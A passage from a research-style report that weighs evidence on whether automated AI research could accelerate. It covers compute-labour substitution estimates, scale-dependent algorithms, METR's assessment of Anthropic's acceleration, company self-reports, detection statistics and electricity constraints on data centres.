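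However, these conditions concern the very long run. For a planner, how far research effort can rise matters more than whether it has a limit. An elasticity of 0.83 rules out endless acceleration but still lets research effort rise up to 32-fold.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divide their spending between compute and employees. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more compute per employee, and the size of the shift indicates how easily it can substitute one for the other. Formally, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

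They fitted two versions of the formula. The first uses raw research compute. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. If research and training compute both grow tenfold, that number stays the same. The reasoning is that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to inform.

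The first version gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means compute and labour can easily replace each other. The second gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

Both versions start from the same two facts, that compute became far cheaper relative to wages and that the companies put a growing share of their spending into it. Buyers who spend a larger share on something that has become cheaper are using it to replace something else, so in the first version compute and labour are substitutes. The second version uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier training runs grew so quickly. By that measure, the companies were spending a larger share on something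 that had become more expensive. Buyers do this when they cannot manage without it, so in the second version compute and labour are complements.

Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were correct, allowing for the size of frontier runs should not have changed the answer. That favours the second version, but its data are weaker. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it never changes in their data. The second version's result is therefore an estimate of the effect of an input that does not vary, and Whitfill and Wu concede that it could be "badly wrong".

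Whitfill and Wu's assumption that training used three times as much compute as experiments is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose model Naam used, cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, though the definitions may differ. If the actual ratio stayed constant, the error would affect only the constant term in Whitfill and Wu's equation and do no harm, but a changing ratio could distort both results.

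The first version's estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. It drops to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when using data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, with a different way of pricing compute. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The formula also treats all labour as equally good, so the data cannot show what faster or cleverer researchers would do with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

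### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Before that study, sceptics mostly used elasticities estimated for manufacturing. One estimate for US manufacturing plants is about 0.7, which would mean that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress only about sixfold. Tom Davidson argued against such a low ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

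Some of Davidson's reasons concern the factory data. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many thousands. Most of the studies also cover only a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and estimates of σ are nearer to 1. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

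Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that raising every researcher at a company to the level of its best would make progress six times faster. If they are right, that improvement alone would reach the maximum speed-up that the manufacturing figure allows.

He also returns to Forethought's point that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. If the computing power needed to run an experiment and to run an AI researcher falls at the same rate, both inputs in the formula grow together. The value of σ then stops mattering, and acceleration again depends on whether r is above 1.

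A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of these that can be run. Davidson responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests, as they already do to some extent. He also argues that past progress does not fit such a strong bottleneck. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

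Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, thinks this overlooks how much larger "small" experiments have become. A test on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips is small beside a full training run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. Leading companies may have managed with few frontier-sized tests because their mid-sized ones had become large enough. Those mid-sized tests would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed.

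Davidson concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1. He argues that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This somewhat understates the difference. When labour has grown a thousandfold, the formula already gives three times as much research effort at σ = 1 as at 0.83, though even at 0.83 research speeds up tenfold. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. His confidence in a high ceiling, which nobody has measured, comes from reasoning about what abundant researchers could do and from conversations with AI researchers.

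### Algorithms that need large training runs

The argument from past progress has another weakness. People usually measure that progress by how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old one. For some algorithms, that reduction depends heavily on the size of the training run.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the clearest example of an improvement that saves more compute at larger scales. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 compared with the older LSTM design in a run of 10^15 operations, and by a factor of 28 at 10^17. They extrapolate to a factor of 91 at the scale used when the transformer was introduced in 2017. Larger runs since then would have widened the gap even without new discoveries.

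Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. For a training run fixed at 10^18 operations, the gain was only 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months, and nearly all of it came from the switch to the transformer.

The 155-fold figure is a better guide to research on fixed chips than the 2.6-fold gain in Tadepalli's lowest estimate. The lower figure leaves out every algorithm whose benefit varies with scale, including the benefit it would bring to a small run. A 155-fold gain in eight years is 0.63 a year on the logarithmic scale. Dividing that by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, 0.86, gives efficiency returns of about 0.73, which is still below 1 but well above the 0.10 that the 2.6-fold gain implies.

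Josephson's team found a similar split. They tested several well-known improvements on a scaled-down, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Together, three improvements that work at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The largest published advances, above all the transformer, cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only in large training runs. Josephson concludes that an explosion depends on how easily AI can find advances of the second kind, which are rare and take large runs to verify. The team tested only one small size of model and left out the training that companies do after the initial stage, which has brought many of the recent gains.

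DeepSeek shows how much a company can do with limited hardware. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at scale.

This weakens Davidson's historical argument. Measured algorithmic progress held up as near-frontier experiments grew scarcer, perhaps because larger training runs kept increasing the gains from algorithms that researchers already had. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would lose that benefit.

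The same evidence can also support the opposite forecast. Forethought's note suggests that each increase in scale opens up a new pool of possible algorithms. Past rates of discovery would then be a poor guide to future ones, and if an explosion began with far more chips than exist today, many improvements might still be unexplored. Scale dependence therefore makes it risky to extrapolate in either direction and makes the number of chips in place when automation arrives more important.

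### Dividing the work among millions of researchers

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a separate limit that more chips would not remove. Trammell is head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI. A manufacturer can always double output by doubling every input and repeating the same process, but two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results.

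One obstacle is the time experiments take. Each step of a training run needs the result of the previous step, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A company could keep improving one model after its main training, or find ways to train with less computation, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Still, Li and colleagues' calculations showed that such a delay would not by itself prevent an explosion.

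The other obstacle is coordination. A million researchers have to choose different promising directions, learn from one another's results and avoid repeating work. AI has large advantages in this, because new copies can start with everything existing copies know and can share code and experiment logs immediately. But copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

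In Trammell's model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer: the raw inputs, or the tools and methods for using them in parallel. There are three possible outcomes when r is high enough for an explosion in the standard model:

- If the methods for working in parallel improve at least as fast as the research inputs grow, the explosion goes ahead as in the standard model.
- If they improve more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
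- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An estimate of r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion, although an estimate below 1 is still evidence against an explosion. Trammell thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion despite this limit, which he sees mainly as a reason to distrust precise dates. Hardly anyone has studied how fast methods for parallel work improve, so the limit makes forecasts less certain by an unknown amount.

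### What changed in November 2026

METR's November report provided some evidence from actual AI-assisted research, estimating that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) works through the report's implications for each stage of the feedback loop.

In the first stage, better models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in labour.

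A shortage of compute would show up in the second stage, where more labour leads to more total research effort. On a strong bottleneck view, the slower-growing input sets the pace. Extra labour should then have made little difference, because the growth of compute had not accelerated. Yet progress sped up about twofold, and Davidson considers the strong views refuted. But he has changed his view of this stage only slightly, because he had always found it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later, and that remains possible.

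In the third stage, research effort produces better models. He thinks the returns here are a little higher than he had assumed, because part of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of these returns instead, since the acceleration must have some cause.

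Under the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling is 2 when σ = 0.5, so a doubling caused entirely by extra labour would rule out any lower elasticity. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the cut-off rises to about 0.63. Neither cut-off excludes the manufacturing figure of 0.7. A doubling also can't easily distinguish between the higher values. With equal weights, it would take 5.2 times the labour at σ = 0.71, 4 times at 1 and 3.3 times at 2. Nobody knows how much effective research labour AI has added precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

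Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before. He has also raised his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating, but more moderately, and writes that it "still could go either way". One of his remaining doubts is that algorithms may need larger runs, although he counts METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks as evidence against this. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

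### How to measure the elasticity

A company could measure σ by cutting the compute of randomly chosen research teams and comparing how far each team improves an algorithm in a fixed time. Ho and Whitfill propose random compute budgets for this purpose. The cut would have to be large, because a small one has almost the same effect at different values of σ. With equal weights, a team that lost 10% of its compute would keep about 95% of its research effort whether σ was 0.5, 1 or 2. A team that lost 90% would keep 18%, 32% or 43% respectively. Researchers could still use the small cut to estimate the weight of compute, which they need in order to calculate σ from the large cut.

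Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour at random as well, using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. But doubling the researchers would multiply research effort by 1.33, 1.41 or 1.46 for the same three elasticities, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish between them.

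Trammell's limit needs a different test, and he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show the group size at which additional agents begin to duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size changes.

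Experiments on small models would not show whether what they find also applies to the largest ones. Ho and Whitfill recommend testing this directly, but a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could run one.

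## Measure whether AI research is already speeding up

The few organisations that could run such a test also hold the best evidence on whether AI research has already sped up, but they publish little of it. Outsiders mostly have to infer the pace from released models and the figures companies choose to share. They are trying to estimate AI R&D acceleration, the ratio of the current rate of AI progress to its earlier rate. A ratio of 2 means one year brings as much progress as two years used to. The ratio includes speedups from every cause, so the part due to AI needs a separate estimate.

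### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

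They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team was not unanimous and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

The main published evidence comes from a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic scores both released and unreleased models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

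Readers cannot check most of the remaining evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the redactions cover "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

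The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

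### How firm the benchmark estimate is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

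The assumption about difficulty matters so much because Anthropic's models have nearly exhausted many of the benchmarks. Once a model solves almost every task, its estimated ability depends on the few it still fails. Such indices usually convert success rates into ability with a logistic curve, on which a rise from 98% to 99% counts about 18 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. A few badly written tasks can then add or hide months of apparent progress. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had become less confident in its own assessment of AI's effect on research because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

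METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, so that some of the later rise is only a correction. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own trend the better guide to its progress. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

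One unusual model can also be mistaken for a trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models. That line had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the jump was equal to about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the line. Anthropic may have trained Mythos with an unusually large amount of compute, in which case later models could fall back towards the old trend.

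Later models made that explanation less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. He thinks adding the newer internal models rules that out, and it raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Someone who watches only product launches would therefore see the acceleration late, if at all.

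Public evidence makes it likely that AI research at Anthropic has sped up, but does not establish that its pace has doubled. The case for a doubling depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, then without AI Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's employees disagreed on the share.

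The main rival explanation is that companies are training models with more computing power, which improves the models even if researchers work no faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

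Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is improving itself, because a change in training methods can also speed up progress without any automation of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

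Employees' accounts suggest that AI may have contributed by letting researchers try more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers saw early signs that it soon might. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

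Anthropic had been more cautious a few months earlier. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

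### From twice the progress to ten times the research speed

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because their work is only one input. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she estimates the researchers' speed-up in three steps.

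**From overall progress to software progress.** Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. She assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so faster software progress must account for all of the acceleration. To double the overall growth rate, software progress must become 3 times as fast if it used to contribute half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it contributed two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

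**From software progress to research labour.** Cotra assumes that research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1, and that progress rises in proportion to research effort. Under these assumptions, labour has to rise by the square of the software acceleration, so a 2- to 3-fold acceleration requires a 4- to 9-fold rise in labour.

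**Allowing for harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to offset this, but the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so the boost from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, but acknowledges that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

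She compares the result to a researcher who gets ten days of work done in one day. This is a stronger claim than saying each researcher has become a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have had the same effect at Anthropic.

The table applies the first two steps to other estimates of the overall acceleration, assuming that software previously supplied half of the growth and that AI labour caused the whole increase.

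| Overall acceleration | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternatives) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternatives) | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's uncertain estimate. The result also depends on how much of a doubling AI caused. If AI caused 80% of it, AI multiplied software progress by about 2.1, and the required labour multiple falls to about 4.6, near the bottom of Cotra's range.

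The assumed role of compute matters about as much. With σ at 2 and equal weights, a two- to threefold increase in research effort takes only 3.3 to 6 times the labour. With σ at 1 and two-thirds of the weight on compute, the same increase takes 8 to 27 times the labour. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore reasonably illustrates why a doubled overall pace implies a large change inside the company, but it is not a measurement.

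She finds some support in informal polls at Anthropic, in which employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But a few months earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged even a fourfold speed-up of every activity, including coding, meetings and thinking, very unlikely.

Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Meeting the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's comparison period included a slow stretch, so progress twice as fast as in that period might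 still be less than twice the company's fastest earlier rate.

### What Google and OpenAI report

Google reached a different conclusion about itself a few weeks before METR's assessment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October alongside a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

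A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), quotes Google as saying that AI agents write most of its production code and fix bugs. Google says this greatly raises efficiency, but a person still has to review each change before submission.

Senior people at Google describe the same period differently. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a discussion of Argon's development that AI progress inside the company was accelerating and that models had begun to help build their successors. He cited Google's earlier Flash models as evidence, according to 凤凰网. In late November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

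Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with the October finding, because AI's contribution can grow while the pace stays steady. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs by itself. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but the number of launches is a poor measure of progress because a company can release several sizes of one model in quick succession without improving the best one any faster.

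Brin's claim is harder to reconcile with the October report. The contrast with Anthropic may be real, since one company can automate its research sooner than another, or it may reflect a difference in what was measured. Google's finding covers the whole research process, while METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks.

Li and colleagues cite a September report in which OpenAI said that, by mid-August, coding agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a human worked. Its researchers were also running more experiments and giving AI more complex tasks. But an agent that runs all day may achieve little, and OpenAI noted that compute had also grown over that period and that human steering still mattered. The figures show that research practice has changed a great deal, but not how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

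### Whether discoveries are arriving faster

If AI speeds up research, discoveries should arrive faster in fields that outsiders can observe. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tests for this using public records up to August. The results differed sharply between fields.

| Field | Evidence by August 2026 | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39, against 6 in all of 2025; the web browser Firefox had 342, against 210 | Sharp acceleration |
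| Mathematics | AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists; monthly combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January to 743 in July | Some acceleration, hard to measure |
| Optimising algorithms | Seven long-running records, including chess software and training speed for small models, showed no clear change | No clear acceleration |

More discoveries do not always mean more valuable ones. Reports of serious vulnerabilities grew more slowly than reports of minor ones, and the number that attackers were known to exploit grew much less than the total. The number of mathematics papers is also a crude measure. The evidence from mathematics has become much stronger since August, especially with the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Li and colleagues report, however, that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

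The records for algorithms are the most relevant to a software intelligence explosion. One comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. METR attributed five contributions to AI, which accounted for a fairly small share of total progress. In another contest, to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record by about 23%, which is not unusual by past standards. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of acceleration.

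METR found this puzzling, since researchers had reported AI systems that improved on the best known solutions at trivial cost. AI companies may be finding improvements and keeping them secret, or people may have spent more money looking for vulnerabilities than for better algorithms. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with developing frontier language models. The public records are therefore evidence against a general acceleration of algorithmic research up to August, but they provide little evidence about what was happening inside the leading companies.

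### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks. Developers can train AI directly on these, as Salvaggio points out, so an index of such tasks could grow twice as fast while the harder parts of research barely changed.

METR began testing in November whether AI research is already speeding up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks relevant to AI research. The rest of the title says that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

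Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one test the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kind of test, was not surprised by the weak results, and said much more work was needed.

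Even coding benchmarks can overstate how useful AI is. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The tests check only whether the code works in the cases someone thought to include, while maintainers also judge whether it fits the rest of the project.

AI's effect on research could still be large, because a researcher who can test many more ideas may make faster progress even if the AI has poor judgement. But the weak results on open-ended tasks suggest that a doubled pace on the index would not mean a doubled pace in every part of AI research.

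### Why self-reports are unreliable

Employees are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster.

That trial tested the tools of early 2025. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described newer data on "how AI accelerates software developers". The old result should no longer count as evidence that AI slows programmers down, but it still shows that people can misjudge whether AI speeds work up or slows it down.

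How researchers word the question also changes the answer. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, so they reported a rising benefit, even if its size is doubtful.

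Anthropic's informal polls are weaker evidence than this survey. Employees voted with emoji reactions in the company's chat system, and METR treated the average of 12 as very loose evidence. The question was also about each person's own work, which may speed up more than research as a whole. An experiment set up in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

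Poor surveys can also make AI's effect look too small. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

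Counting output avoids relying on memory, but it can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and warned that this "almost certainly" overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that new lines of code match the old ones in quality and length, and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

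### How many improvements an observer needs to see

Even with perfect data, an acceleration would take time to detect, because improvements arrive at irregular intervals and several in quick succession may be luck. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell steady growth from growth that keeps accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

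They assumed an ideal observer, who sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the earlier rate exactly, and knows how much each improvement would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, with returns to research, r, of 1.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Each improvement makes software better by | Improvements needed | Expected wait | Pace of progress by then | Average time left before the formula reaches infinity |
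|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times the start | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 0.3 months |

Small, frequent improvements give much earlier warning than large, rare ones. A 1% improvement to the software shortens the average wait for the next one by only about 0.4%, far too little to notice, but the evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. Each large improvement changes the pace more, but by the time the observer has seen enough of them, most of the explosion is over.

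Real observers are in a much worse position because outsiders see finished models, each of which combines many improvements. Li and colleagues prove that no summary of the full record can do better than the record itself. An observer who has to estimate the earlier rate from the same data would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved that figure. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

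The test also compares only two possibilities, steady growth and growth that accelerates from the beginning. METR's data raise a third, that AI sped up research once and progress will now continue at the new rate. Telling this apart from continuing acceleration requires measurements from after the jump, and METR had only a year of them. The thresholds are valid only if the observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements. A government agency that repeated the test after every new model would need a stricter standard, because each repetition is another chance for a false alarm.

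## Estimate the limits of power, chips and data

Much of the argument about self-improvement holds the stock of chips fixed, but companies are adding chips quickly. How long they can keep doing so depends on electricity, factories and local consent. Sceptics cite these limits, along with shortages of training data and the laws of physics, as reasons why AI cannot improve at a runaway pace. Whether such a limit refutes a forecast depends on whether it caps the level AI can reach, slows progress or only postpones it.

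If a milestone requires eight times today's computing power, and computing power doubles every nine months, the milestone is 27 months away. A one-off delay of a year would move it to 39 months. A limit that slowed doubling to every 18 months would move it to 54 months. A ceiling at four times today's computing power would rule the milestone out, unless better software reduced the compute it needs. Sceptics often present evidence of a delay as evidence of a ceiling.

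### Electricity and grid connections

The power supply determines how many accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, a site can use. If each accelerator takes about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, networking and other overheads, a site with one gigawatt (1,000,000 kilowatts) can run about 670,000 of them. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for a real site, the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle, which has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

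Newer chips draw more power, so a gigawatt runs fewer of them. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for overheads, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 2.5 kilowatts, and a gigawatt runs 400,000 of them. A gigawatt of newer chips still does more computing than a gigawatt of older ones, because newer chips perform more calculations per watt. Analysts therefore usually count computing power in H100 equivalents rather than chips.

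By the same method, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, close to New York State's peak demand. Connecting more chips to power is slow. The construction time below comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and the other waits come from *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

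| What a company needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Electrical transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |
| A data centre, from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years |

Companies can often build a data centre faster than they can connect it to the grid, so some generate their own power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 gigawatts of planned onsite gas projects for US data centres. But only about a fifth of the US projects have begun clearing land or building, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A reliable onsite supply also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and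 turbine orders had already jumped 70% in 2025. The IEA expects onsite gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

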